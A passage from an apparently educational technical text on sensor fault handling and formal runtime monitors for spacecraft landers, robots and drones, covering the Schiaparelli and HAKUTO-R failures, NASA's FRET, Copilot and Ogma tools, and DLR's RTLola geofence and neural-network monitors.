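The filter therefore needed limits that varied with the terrain ahead, as an orbiting spacecraft's limits vary with its operating mode. A change of landing site should have triggered a review of every limit that depended on terrain.

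### Which of two disagreeing values is wrong

Schiaparelli lacked a range check on its altitude, and HAKUTO-R relied too heavily on a consistency check. The designers of both landers had also decided in advance to suspect the instrument measuring the distance to the ground if it disagreed with another source, but that instrument was correct both times.

A failed consistency check can mean that one or both values are wrong, or that the two values describe different quantities. A laser measures height above the ground directly below, while an estimate based on motion describes height above a reference surface unless the software corrects it for terrain. At a crater rim, the two can differ by kilometres even if both are accurate.

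A third independent source could resolve the disagreement by agreeing with one of the other two. A second laser of the same type would protect against a broken unit. It would also have measured the 3 km change at the rim, so a vote among the two lasers and the motion-based estimate would have kept the correct altitude. The same vote could give the wrong result if a shared weakness affected both lasers.

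Physical limits offer another way to decide. Schiaparelli could not be below ground while its radar received echoes from the surface several kilometres away. Such a test shows that the values cannot all be right, and further evidence can then identify the faulty one. On Schiaparelli, the range was plausible but the altitude calculated from it was impossible, which pointed to an error in the attitude, the only other input to the formula.

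The direction of a sudden change is less reliable evidence. The inquiry's recommended check on changes in altitude would have caught Schiaparelli's jump to a negative value. The same kind of check on HAKUTO-R's laser, with a limit suited to a plain, would have rejected the correct reading again. A designer can allow for this by comparing the reading with a terrain map. If the map shows a 3 km drop near the lander's estimated position, the laser reading should change by about that much, and a reading that did not change would be suspicious. The comparison requires a position estimate accurate enough to show which side of the rim the lander is on.

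### When to readmit a rejected sensor

HAKUTO-R's first rejection of the laser rangefinder led to the crash because the laser never influenced the altitude estimate again. Mehta presumes that the software kept rejecting the higher readings because it had classified the rangefinder as failed. Software can keep rejecting a sensor by giving it a permanent fault status or by testing every new reading against the estimate. Both methods have the same result here, because the software needs the laser to correct the estimate but won't use it until its readings agree with the uncorrected estimate.

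Suppose a lander's estimated altitude is 4,000 m, its laser reads 7,000 m, and its filter accepts differences of up to 500 m. The software rejects the reading. If the lander then descends 1,000 m, the estimate becomes 3,000 m and the laser reads 6,000 m. The gap is still 3,000 m, so the software rejects the laser again, even though both values fell by the same 1,000 m.

That agreement could provide a better rule for readmitting a rejected sensor. A designer could require changes in its readings to match the measured motion over a set number of samples, so that a persistence count is used to readmit a sensor instead of to declare a fault. A laser stuck at 7,000 m would fail this test, while the working laser in the example would pass. A laser with a constant error of 3,000 m would also pass, so the designer would still want a map or another source before making a large correction.

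Another approach is to widen the accepted difference the longer the estimate goes without correction, because the estimate becomes more uncertain. Navigation filters commonly track this uncertainty. If the limit in the example grew by 5 m for every second without an accepted reading, it would reach 3,000 m after 500 seconds. This might be fast enough in orbit but too slow in the last part of a landing. With faster growth, the laser's readings would be accepted again sooner, but so would more bad readings from a sensor that really had failed.

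A post-condition check could also have helped at the end of HAKUTO-R's descent. Touchdown should follow almost immediately once the estimated altitude reaches zero, so the check could have reported a failed landing when several seconds passed without contact. That would have cast doubt on the altitude estimate and given the software a reason to try the rejected laser again. It is uncertain whether this could have saved the mission. A free fall from 5 km on the Moon reaches about 127 m/s, and the lander would have needed enough fuel to remove whatever speed it gained on the way down.

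### Responses when the lander cannot stop

A lander that cannot enter safe mode can still postpone steps that it cannot undo, such as dropping its parachute. Schiaparelli's thrusters should have started about 30 seconds before the planned landing at 14:48:05, so the software had roughly 40 seconds to spare when it dropped the parachute. It could have used that time to check the altitude, but it could not have waited indefinitely, because the parachute alone could not slow the lander enough for a soft landing.

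After waiting, the software needs a way to continue without the doubtful value. The inquiry believed that Schiaparelli might still have landed after mishandling the saturation if it had used its radar to determine its attitude. Three of the radar's four beams were evenly spaced around the central one, each pointing 20 degrees away from it. Over level ground, these three would measure equal ranges if the lander was upright and different ranges if it was tilted. The software could therefore have estimated the tilt without the corrupted attitude, though less accurately over sloping ground.

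In *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Mission Lesson Learnt*, Martella (2017), an engineer at the prime contractor Thales Alenia Space, describes studying whether a lander could recover in a similar way, by discarding the attitude it had maintained since separation and establishing a new one by a different method. This recovery mode would need its own tests, including tests of the switch into it, because it would run only after something had gone wrong.

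Whether to keep using a suspect sensor depends on what other measurements are available. Schiaparelli's designers were right that it needed the radar, but they combined the radar data with an attitude estimate that nobody had checked. Rejecting HAKUTO-R's laser data removed a possible fault, but it also removed the only accurate measurement of altitude. The lander could keep flying without the laser, but it could not land safely because nothing else could correct its motion-based estimate.

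### What ispace changed for Mission 2

ispace's second lander, Resilience, had the same basic design. Science Japan reports that the company kept the landing software in principle, simulated more flight paths and adjusted the software to cope with the effects that it found. Ujiie said the company had "not made any major changes". The new landing site was in Mare Frigoris, a lava plain, and Ujiie said in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* that the team had chosen the approach to it carefully.

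The laser rangefinder was also new, because the supplier had stopped making the previous model. Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* reports that the replacement was on its first flight. During the landing attempt on 6 June 2025, it produced valid readings far too late. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #228*, puts the first valid readings at around 1 km above the surface, while Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, puts them below half a mile (800 m).

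The lander crashed after contact ended, when it was 193 m above the surface and moving at 42 m/s. Stopping within that distance would have required a deceleration of 42²/(2 × 193) ≈ 4.6 m/s², in addition to the 1.6 m/s² needed to counter the Moon's gravity.

ispace (2025) attributed the loss to the rangefinder's hardware and ruled out the landing software as a cause. The company concluded that the sensor had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. It also maintained that its software fixes after Mission 1 had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025). The flight provides only limited evidence for this, because the lander approached a plain and had no valid laser readings for most of the descent. It did not have to decide whether to accept a correct reading after a sudden change of several kilometres.

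ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026) on the loss found that the laser rangefinder was again the only source of accurate altitude data. The fault-handling requirements covered the failure of one sensor of each type, but not of both laser units together. Engineers had identified poor laser performance as a risk and told management, but the software had no alternative plan for it. The reviewers also concluded that management had misjudged the risk, mainly its probability.

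A consistency check needs a second reading to compare, so it could not have solved this problem. A monitor with a deadline could have reported that no valid laser reading had arrived by a certain point in the descent. For that warning to be useful, ispace would also have needed another way to measure altitude or a descent plan that gave the laser more time to recover. The lander began its descent with about 4% more propellant than the planned usable maximum, and the review recommended using such reserves for a safer approach.

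Mehta speculates that ispace had probably not tested the rangefinder in space before the descent. The lander started down from an orbit about 100 km high, which may have been too high for such a test. But a test does not always require a low orbit, since India's Chandrayaan-3 checked its rangefinder in lunar orbit by measuring the distance to its own propulsion module. A failed test would have revealed the problem while the lander could still stay in orbit.

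The review's main technical recommendation was terrain-relative navigation, which finds a lander's position by matching images of the ground with a map. The reviewers said this system should not depend on an existing altitude estimate. Otherwise, a wrong estimate could corrupt the measurement meant to correct it, much as Schiaparelli's wrong attitude estimate corrupted the altitude calculated from its radar data. ispace plans to introduce the system on its Series-3 lander and to add an analysis of mission-critical failures to its design process. Its next landing mission is scheduled for 2028.

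## Turning a written requirement into a monitor: NASA's tools

NASA's Limit Checker cannot check rules with deadlines. An engineer could program them by hand, but English requirements are often ambiguous and timing code is easy to get wrong. NASA offers three open-source tools that automate much of the work. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is an editor for writing requirements in a restricted English with a fixed meaning. Copilot generates the monitor's C code from a short formal specification. Ogma converts FRET's output into Copilot's language and packages the finished monitor for use in robot or flight software.

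*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) takes one requirement through all three tools. ROS 2 is a widely used set of software for building robots, in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. The example is a four-rotor aircraft flying over a city. Strong wind makes its motors draw more current, and if this lasts too long, the aircraft may run out of energy before it reaches its destination. The requirement is that if a motor's current stays above a threshold for 10 seconds while the wind speed is also above a threshold, the current must return to its threshold or below within 10 seconds.

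### Writing the requirement in FRET

A sentence in FRETish, FRET's restricted English, has up to six fields. The wind requirement fills them as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope (the mode or period in which the rule applies) | Empty, so the rule always applies |
| Condition | `persisted(10, current_consumption > cc_t & wind_speed > ws_t)` |
| Component | `ROS_component` |
| Keyword | `shall` |
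| Timing | `within 10 seconds` |
| Response | `current_consumption <= cc_t` |

The word "persisted" adds a persistence count to the requirement. The condition becomes true once both values have been high for the previous 10 time steps and are still high, which takes 11 consecutive samples. FRET explains the requirement in words and with a diagram, and it has a simulator in which an engineer can change the signals step by step and see when the requirement fails.

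The English version makes it easy to miss that the current can stay high for about 20 seconds before a violation, 10 to meet the condition and 10 to recover, and that the obligation remains even if the wind drops during that time. The English version refers to "motor n", while the FRETish version has a single variable for current. FRETish has no way to write "for every motor", so an engineer would need one copy of the rule for each motor. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, met the same limitation with the sensors of an aircraft engine and worked around it with a naming convention.

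### Temporal operators for the future and the past

FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic, in one version about the future and another about the past. The main operators come in pairs.

| Meaning | Future | Past |
|---|---|---|
| At the neighbouring moment | X a: a holds at the next moment | Y a: a held at the previous moment |
| At some moment | ♢a: a holds now or later | P a: a holds now or held earlier |
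| At every moment | □a: a holds from now on | H a: a has held until now |
| Between two events | a U b: a holds until b does | a S b: a has held since b did |

Numbers in brackets limit an operator to a stretch of time. Let c be the moment when the wind condition becomes true and r the statement that the current is at or below its threshold. The requirement is then

□(c → ♢[0,10] r),

or, in one possible past form,

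H(P[10,10] c → P[0,10] r).

In the past form, if c occurred exactly 10 seconds ago, r must have held at some point since. If c occurs 30 seconds into the flight and the current never falls, both versions are violated at 40 seconds, so rewriting the rule gives no earlier warning.

It does make the monitor simpler. At 30 seconds the future formula has no value yet, so a monitor has to keep the question open, perhaps alongside others. A past formula has a value at every sample, and the monitor can calculate it from the new sample and a few stored results:

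- H a is true now if a is true now and H a was true one step ago.
- a S b is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and a S b was true one step ago.

Each of these operators needs only one stored bit, however long the flight lasts, which is why designers of online monitors favour past-time operators. Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, reports that a monitoring library built this way takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation.

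### Requirements that a run can refute but never confirm

As with the drone's area rule, a monitor can detect when a rule that must always hold is broken, but it cannot confirm that the rule holds until the run ends. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits the undecided verdict into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". The paper's robot arm is meant to capture spent rocket stages, and one rule requires that its depth camera never return an empty image. As long as the images contain data, the verdict is "currently satisfied". An empty image changes the verdict permanently to "violated", and it becomes "satisfied" only if the run ends without one.

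Conversely, a run can confirm but never refute the rule that the drone must eventually land. A run can neither confirm nor refute the rule "whenever the operator calls the robot, it eventually returns", or □(call → ♢return). A robot that has ignored a call for an hour may still come back, and one that has answered every call so far may ignore the next. Computer scientists call such a rule non-monitorable because no online monitor can ever reach a final verdict on it. If the rule has a five-minute deadline, a run can refute it but still can't confirm it while more calls may come. The wind requirement is of this kind.

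A rule can also be impossible to monitor for practical reasons. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives the examples of properties that depend on hidden physical states and properties that take longer to evaluate than the system's time limits allow.

### Generating the code with Copilot

NASA says Copilot began as a research project in 2008. It treats every signal as a stream with one value per time step. Before generating code, it checks that each calculation uses only past values, and a limited number of them, so the memory a monitor needs is known in advance.

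Scott and colleagues show how this works with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, then calls one function if the average is below 18 °C and another if it is above 21 °C. The generated C code keeps the five values in a ring buffer, a fixed array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. The code contains no loops or recursion, so each step takes a similar, small amount of time and memory use does not grow during a flight.

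The buffer needs initial values, and the specification in this example fills it with five readings of 19.5 °C. The first average is therefore 19.5 °C even in a freezing room. Copilot reproduces this behaviour, so the engineer has to decide whether made-up starting values are acceptable.

### Connecting the monitor to a robot with Ogma

The generated monitor is a function, and another program has to supply the latest current and wind speed, call the function and react to a violation. Ogma generates that program. The engineer provides a file that pairs each variable with a topic and a data type, for example `current_consumption` with the topic `motor/current`. The program runs the monitor each time a new value arrives and publishes a message if the requirement is violated, but it doesn't block or correct anything. For NASA's core Flight System, Ogma generates a similar application that listens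 to the flight software's message bus.

A correct monitor can still give wrong results at this stage. If the file pairs a variable with the wrong topic, the monitor tests the wrong signal, much as a wrong byte offset would make the Limit Checker test the wrong data. Timing can also cause errors, because Copilot does not fix the length of a time step. If the current arrives ten times a second and the wind speed once, the program takes 11 steps a second, and a condition meant to last 10 seconds could become true in less than one. Perez and colleagues list evaluation on a fixed clock as future work.

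The violation message is also empty, and the monitor publishes it only when it detects a violation. A crashed monitor publishes nothing either, so an operator would need a separate signal to show that the monitor is still running.

*Monitoring ROS2* demonstrates the tools without a robot trial. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues used them on a NASA rover with a noisy position sensor. They moved the rover on and off a table while a Copilot monitor checked for impossible changes of location. The violations it counted coincided with unreasonable estimates of position and speed.

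### What formalising the requirements revealed

The rocket-stage study gives better evidence of what formalising requirements can reveal, because its authors compared the requirements with a working robot. They wrote 20 requirements in FRETish and built monitors for eight of them, using a different tool from Ogma and checking logs after each run. In simulation the robot met all eight. On the physical arm, two failed:

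- The gripper had to apply a force of 180 N. This was also its maximum, and it could not always reach it. The team changed the requirement to 100–180 N after experiments.
- The arm had to pull the captured stage at least 0.3 m, but its safety mode stopped it earlier. The team lowered the minimum to 0.2 m.

In both cases, the monitor worked correctly and the requirement was unrealistic. Relaxing a requirement to suit the hardware is reasonable only if the weaker version is still safe. A deliberate fault gave some evidence on this when the stage slipped out of the gripper at 40 N and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations.

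The published list of requirements has other problems. One requirement states that the software must generate "several" possible grasping points, but its FRETish version only requires the number of points to be at least zero. An empty list satisfies it, so no monitor generated from that formula could report a violation. The paper also gives the pulling distance in metres in its list and in centimetres where it discusses the change. Writing the requirement in FRETish would not expose such a mistake, because the formula contains only the number without the unit.

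Formalising requirements can also show how much an English document leaves out. For the aircraft engine, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues started with 14 requirements from an industrial partner and ended with 42. The other 28 came from discussions with experts and from the partner's test cases.

### Measuring the margin

Researchers call a verdict's margin its robustness, and a monitor can calculate one even for a rule that combines several variables. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its speed v below 5 m/s whenever its distance d from a person is less than 10 m:

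□(d < 10 → v < 5).

At each moment, then, either the distance d must be at least 10 m or the speed v must be below 5 m/s. To calculate the margin, the monitor replaces each comparison with the amount by which it holds, which is d − 10 for the distance and 5 − v for the speed. It replaces "or" with the larger of the two numbers, because only one part has to be true, and would replace "and" with the smaller. The margin of each sample is therefore max(d − 10, 5 − v).

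| Sample | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 10 | 5 − v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.4 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A negative margin means a violation, so the robot breaks the rule at the third sample. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin over time, and the margin for the whole run is therefore −0.4.

The 2 is in metres and the 0.5 and −0.4 are in metres per second, but the formula compares them as if they were the same quantity. If the robot reported its speed in millimetres per second, the third sample would give −2 and −400, so the margin would become −2 and would measure distance instead of speed. The verdict would stay the same, because rescaling a quantity does not change its sign, but a warning level such as "margin below 1" would have no consistent meaning. A designer can divide each part by a typical value,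 but someone still has to choose those values. Using 10 m and 5 m/s gives margins of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.08, and treats 1 m of distance as equivalent to 0.5 m/s of speed.

A large margin does not always leave much time to react. Suppose that at the first sample the robot is driving straight at a person standing still, and can brake at 3 m/s². Slowing from 6 to 5 m/s takes (6² − 5²)/(2 × 3) ≈ 1.8 m, and the robot has only 2 m before the rule applies. It must brake almost at once, although this sample has the largest margin of the three.

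### Checking predicted futures with SplitLTL

A monitor that uses only past samples reports the robot's speeding after it has already happened. But many robots plan by predicting several possible paths for the next few seconds and choosing one. Ulus proposes Split Linear Temporal Logic (SplitLTL), which applies requirements to these predictions.

Each rule has a past formula, which the monitor checks against what has happened, and a future formula, which it checks against every predicted path. If the past formula is true, the monitor removes the paths that violate the future formula. Otherwise, the rule removes nothing. For the delivery robot, the past formula could be (¬clear) S near, meaning that a person has come within 10 m and no all-clear has followed. The future formula could be □(v < 5). After a person comes near, and until the all-clear, the planner could then choose only among paths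 that stay below 5 m/s.

A predicted path is already complete when the monitor receives it, so the monitor can read it backwards from the last state. This turns future operators into past ones, and the same fast code can evaluate both formulas. The number of paths may still be a problem. Ulus expects planners to produce thousands of paths with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking a single rule on 1,000 paths of 300 states would take 30 milliseconds. A robot that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each cycle.

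Ulus describes the design without a robot trial. The protection it offers depends on accurate predictions. If the planner wrongly predicts that a person will stand still, the monitor may accept a path that leads to a collision. The robot also needs a fallback for when the monitor rejects every path.

### What "correct by construction" covers

Developers sometimes call code generated from a formal specification "correct by construction". For a monitor, this can only apply to the translation from specification to code. Scott and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the C code matches the Copilot specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification enforces what people intended.

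Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier to check Copilot's translation of specifications into C. It tries to prove that each generated monitor responds to every input exactly as its specification does. While developing it, they found errors in Copilot. For example, the function that returns the sign of a number should give 0 for 0, but the generated code gave 1. Other errors involved unsafe use of memory. Copilot's developers have fixed all of these errors. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown verified monitors on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof is still valid only if the C compiler and the tool's own models of both languages are correct.

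Validation is harder because the intention exists only in people's heads. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* gives the example of a car that must keep five metres from any object in its path. The rule is precise, but it may not be what the safety expert wanted. A similar problem arises with the NASA rover, whose position quality can be critical, low or good. One FRETish rule requires a critical value to become low within a second. If the three levels exclude each other, a jump straight from critical to good violates the rule even though the quality has improved, so a monitor that translated the rule perfectly would still raise a false alarm.

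Engineers can catch some mistakes in a rule by proving that it has properties any correct version should have. For a rule that keeps two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, NASA researchers proved that the result is the same from either aircraft's point of view. This check would reveal many sign errors, but not a wrong separation distance. Engineers can also run a second, independently written monitor on the same data, as *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) does for simulated medical evacuations. If the two monitors agree, a coding error is less likely, but both would share any mistake in the rules.

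A proof about the code does not show that its inputs are accurate. If the delivery robot's camera misses a person 3 m away and the software reports the nearest person at 50 m, the speed rule holds on that data with a margin of at least 40. Schiaparelli's altitude test failed in the same way, because it worked as written but used a false value. Goodloe adds that the data a rule needs may not be available, in which case engineers have to add sensors or rewrite the rule.

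### Language models that draft monitors

Translating English into temporal logic takes time and skill, so it is an attractive task for language models. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on 15 requirements that did not follow a fixed format like FRETish. They paired the formulas with model-written explanations for non-experts. But if a model misreads a requirement, its explanation may repeat the mistake.

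*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that foundation models draft monitors as well, using a procedure called propose-verify-refine. The model writes a draft, and a separate tool, such as a proof checker, tests it. If the draft fails, the tool returns the error or a counterexample and the model tries again. Engineers accept a draft only on evidence they can check without the model, so they don't have to trust it. Under the proposal, they also check that each specification is free of contradictions, can be traced to a system requirement and agrees with the system's observed behaviour.

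These safeguards work best when the requirement is already formal, because a tool can then prove that the monitor matches it, but no tool can prove that a formula matches an English sentence. Suppose a model translates the delivery robot's rule as □(d < 10 ∧ v < 5). The formula is well formed and free of contradictions, and Copilot could compile it faithfully, but it requires the robot to stay within 10 m of a person at all times.

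Samples with known answers would expose this error, because the first sample above, 12 m and 6 m/s, should pass and the faulty formula rejects it. But the three samples would not catch a draft that allowed exactly 5 m/s, so the engineer should add cases at the limits. The expected answers have to come from a person who understands the requirement, because a model that misread the sentence could get them wrong in the same way.

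## Requirement monitors in flight: the German Aerospace Center's drones

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have flown monitors generated from formal requirements on several unmanned aircraft. Sebastian Schirmer of DLR describes many of these experiments in a thesis on specifying monitors, defended in February 2026. The monitors check whether an aircraft stays inside its permitted area, whether it follows its planned route, and whether a neural network that detects people at a landing site is producing trustworthy output. Schirmer and colleagues wrote the requirements in RTLola, a monitoring language from Saarland University and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security.

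### How RTLola turns readings into verdicts

Temporal logic mainly describes the order of events and deadlines. RTLola can also calculate averages, counts and distances, which a geofence needs. An RTLola specification has input streams, which carry readings from the aircraft, and output streams, which the monitor calculates from inputs or other outputs. A trigger sends a message when its condition is true.

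The following specification adapts one of Schirmer's examples to a drone with a 120 m ceiling:

```
input altitude: Float32
output average @1Hz := altitude.aggregate(over: 2s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
output too_high @altitude := altitude > 120.0 or average.hold(or: 0.0) > 110.0
trigger too_high "Descend"
```

The second line runs once per second and averages the readings from the last two seconds. The third runs whenever a new reading arrives, and tests that reading against 120 m and the latest average against 110 m. Suppose the drone climbs at 3 m/s and the altimeter reports once per second, halfway between calculations of the average.

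| Time (s) | New reading (m) | Latest average (m) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 107 | 0 (default) | No |
| 1.5 | 110 | 107 | No |
| 2.5 | 113 | 108.5 | No |
| 3.5 | 116 | 111.5 | Yes |

The 120 m test alone would have triggered two seconds later, at a reading of 122 m. The drawback of warning earlier is that a drone cruising legally at 115 m triggers the warning all the time.

RTLola measures its windows in seconds, so a sensor that reports more often does not shorten them. This avoids the problem with Copilot, whose time steps have no fixed length. RTLola also requires the engineer to decide what happens when two inputs arrive at different times. For example, it rejects a specification that adds a speed to a wind reading unless the two always arrive together or the engineer has stated which older value to use. The tools calculate the monitor's memory use before the flight.

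### The geofence monitor

A geofence is usually a polygon on a map. For each new position, the monitor calculates where the straight line from the previous position would meet each side of the polygon. Suppose a drone moves from (40, 90) to (60, 110), in metres, and one side of the fence runs along y = 100 from x = 0 to x = 200. The drone's path lies on the line y = x + 50, which meets the side at (50, 100). This point is on both the path and the side, so the monitor reports a crossing.

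Schirmer chose this method partly because the calculation for each side of the fence is independent of the others, so a chip can do them all at once. But vertical and parallel lines need separate rules, which made the specification much longer. The method also detects only crossings, so a monitor that restarts while the drone is outside the fence reports nothing until the drone crosses it again.

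DLR's superARTIS is an unmanned helicopter that can carry 85 kg. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, compiled three specifications for it into circuits on an FPGA, a configurable chip that shares no processor time or memory with the flight software. Each specification needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 W of power. The team then replayed logs from past missions at their original speed, through a control computer identical to the one on the aircraft. In one mode the recorded path crossed the geofence 12 times, and the monitor detected every crossing. Some of these may have been errors in the position estimate, which the geofence check does not separate from real crossings.

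The other two specifications check the satellite receiver for such errors, both on its own and against the motion sensors. In a test, the team pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, where reflected signals caused speed errors of up to 1.5 m/s. The monitors raised 113 alarms about the receiver and 36 about its disagreement with the motion sensors. Many of the 113 alarms had the same cause, so the total is a poor measure of the number of separate faults.

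Schirmer reports that the geofence monitor has since flown on the helicopter. A later version estimates the distance to each side of the fence and the time until a crossing. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) developed it with Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft, and describe the work in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*. They tested their monitors first on logs, then in simulation and on the aircraft's hardware, changing only the code that connects the specification to its data. In a test flight of the VoloDrone, which can carry 200 kg of cargo, the monitor ran in the ground station and reported to the remote pilot. Running it there keeps it separate from the flight software, but the monitor receives no data if the radio link is lost.

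### How far inside the fence the monitor must react

To keep the drone inside, the monitor must react at a distance from the fence of at least

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed towards the fence, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. The drone in the earlier example flew at 15 m/s and braked at 3 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.5 s instead of one second, it needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m instead of 52.5 m.

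A fixed warning time is a poor substitute for this calculation because the time the drone needs increases with its speed. At 15 m/s it needs 45 m, or three seconds of flight. At 20 m/s it needs about 77 m, or 3.8 seconds, so a monitor set to react three seconds before a crossing would react too late.

Wind changes the distance because v is the speed over the ground. If the drone flies at 15 m/s through the air with a tailwind of 6.3 m/s, its ground speed is 21.3 m/s and the distance rises to about 86 m. Position error adds to the margin, so if the true position can be 5 m closer to the fence than the estimate, the monitor must react 5 m earlier. Old data also require a larger margin, because with one position update per second, a drone at 15 m/s can travel almost 15 m past the threshold before the monitor receives a position beyond it.

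A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away. The radius of a level turn is

r = v²/(g tan φ),

where g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. At 15 m/s and a bank of 30°, the radius is about 40 m. An aircraft flying straight at the fence moves forward by that distance before it is parallel to the fence, so it needs about 47 m including the reaction time, and more if it rolls slowly into the turn. The quarter turn takes 4.2 seconds, during which a 6.3 m/s tailwind carries the aircraft another 26 m towards the fence. It must then turn further to stop drifting outwards. Turning back completely takes about 80 m of width, which a narrow corridor may not have.

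### When the response is to end the flight

For larger drones, the last resort may be to bring the aircraft down at once. Under the European risk assessment that Schirmer used, the normal flight area has a contingency zone around it and a ground risk buffer beyond that. An aircraft that leaves the normal area starts a contingency procedure. If it also leaves the contingency zone, it terminates the flight and should hit the ground within the buffer.

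Schirmer tested the size of this buffer in simulation because crashing real aircraft is expensive. The simulated aircraft came from ALAADy, a DLR project on carrying up to a tonne of cargo at low altitude. An RTLola monitor ended each flight at the same point on the fence, with the aircraft turning left, turning right or flying straight. Altitudes were 60, 100 and 140 m, and winds ranged from none to 12.4 m/s.

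Two fixed-wing designs came down by parachute and always stayed within their 400 m buffer. The third, a gyrocopter, cut its engine and descended on its freely spinning rotor. It had a 1,200 m buffer but went beyond it in a few runs in strong wind. The hardest case was flying straight at the fence with a tailwind, because the gyrocopter had trouble entering the intended spiral.

The monitor triggered as specified in these runs, but the specified distance was too short for the gyrocopter. Schirmer suggests a larger buffer or a ban on flying in such winds. There is not always room for a larger buffer. DLR's FencyCreator, a program that generates geofence specifications from a map, also checks whether the buffers leave a usable flight area. In one example, buffers totalling 320 m left the area in one piece, but buffers totalling 400 m cut it in two at a narrow point, so no permitted route reached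 the destination. The simulator has no formal qualification, so engineers would have to check its results by other means before relying on them for a permit.

### Monitoring the flight path

A drone can stay inside its geofence and still fly the wrong route or hover until its battery is empty. DLR tested a monitor for these problems in October 2022 at its test centre near Cochstedt, as part of a campaign of 12 flights with a six-rotor drone. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe the campaign. The mission had ten waypoints, numbered 0 to 9, and the monitor checked two requirements:

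- The drone must stay within 10 m of the straight lines between waypoints.
- It must come within 5 m of each waypoint, in order, and take no more than 30 seconds from one to the next.

For the second requirement, the monitor adds one second to a timer every second and resets it when the drone reaches the next waypoint.

In the published flight, the drone stayed within 10 m of its route until the mission ended and it flew home. The timer ran out before the drone reached Waypoint 4, and the drone never came within 5 m of Waypoint 9, but the distance check alone would have detected neither problem.

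The drone may have behaved correctly despite these violations. In ten of the 12 flights it flew at 5 m/s, which covers 150 m in 30 seconds, so a much longer leg would break the time limit even on a perfect flight. An autopilot that treats a waypoint as reached from more than 5 m away would end the mission before satisfying the monitor. Engineers would have to investigate whether the behaviour or the requirement was wrong, as with the robot arm whose gripper could not reach its required force.

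### Checking a neural network that looks for people

The Cochstedt flights were mainly meant to test a neural network that finds people in images from a downward-facing camera. An air taxi could use it to abort a landing when someone is standing on the landing site. A false detection can cause an unnecessary diversion, but if the network misses someone, the aircraft may land on them. DLR used mannequins in the tests, so the drone did not have to fly over people.

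The team defined the network's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for: a height of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, a camera within 10° of vertical and a position inside the test area. A monitor checked these conditions during the flight and marked detections made outside them as untrustworthy.

To measure the monitor's effect, Torens and colleagues labelled 587 randomly chosen images from the 6,993 recorded. Across all 587, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images taken within the design domain, 96% of its detections were correct and it found 87% of the mannequins. The size of the gain depends partly on the choice of flights, since half of the 12 deliberately broke a limit on height, speed or camera angle. The monitor does not improve the network itself, and someone or something else has to check the landing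 site whenever the monitor rejects the network's output.

The domain check covers flight conditions, so it would accept images from a dirty lens. For the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. Brightness, colour saturation and contrast hardly changed, but a measure of the number of edges in an image fell to at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other flights. A simple lower limit on that measure would have caught this fault, although milder blur might be harder to distinguish from normal images.

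Another DLR monitor compares the network's output with data from a second sensor. *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes a 15.5 kg drone fitted with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions. A conventional image-processing program searches the LiDAR's images for compact objects, or blobs, about 20 times a second. The neural network runs about three times a second and draws a box around each supposed person. The monitor accepts a box only if a blob from the last 200 milliseconds lies entirely inside it.

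The two images have different resolutions and fields of view, so the monitor must first convert each blob's position. The conversion formula works only within a certain range of altitudes, so this monitor also has a limited domain. In the published examples, the monitor confirms two correct detections and rejects a false one. Baumeister and colleagues do not give error rates, and the percentages Torens and colleagues report are for the domain check.

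This comparison can remove false detections, but it cannot find a person the network has missed. Missing a person is the more dangerous error, and the comparison could make it more common, because the monitor rejects a correct detection if the LiDAR program overlooks the person. For a landing decision, it might be safer to treat the site as occupied when either sensor detects something there, although this would cause more aborted landings.

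### What the flights can show about rare failures

Flights and replays show that the monitors run on aircraft hardware, receive the right data and produce sensible verdicts, but they are much weaker evidence about rare failures. The monitor on superARTIS detected all 12 crossings, which doesn't rule out a substantial error rate, because a monitor that misses one crossing in five would still have about a 7% chance of detecting 12 in a row. The 12 crossings also came from a single mission, which makes them less informative than 12 unrelated ones.

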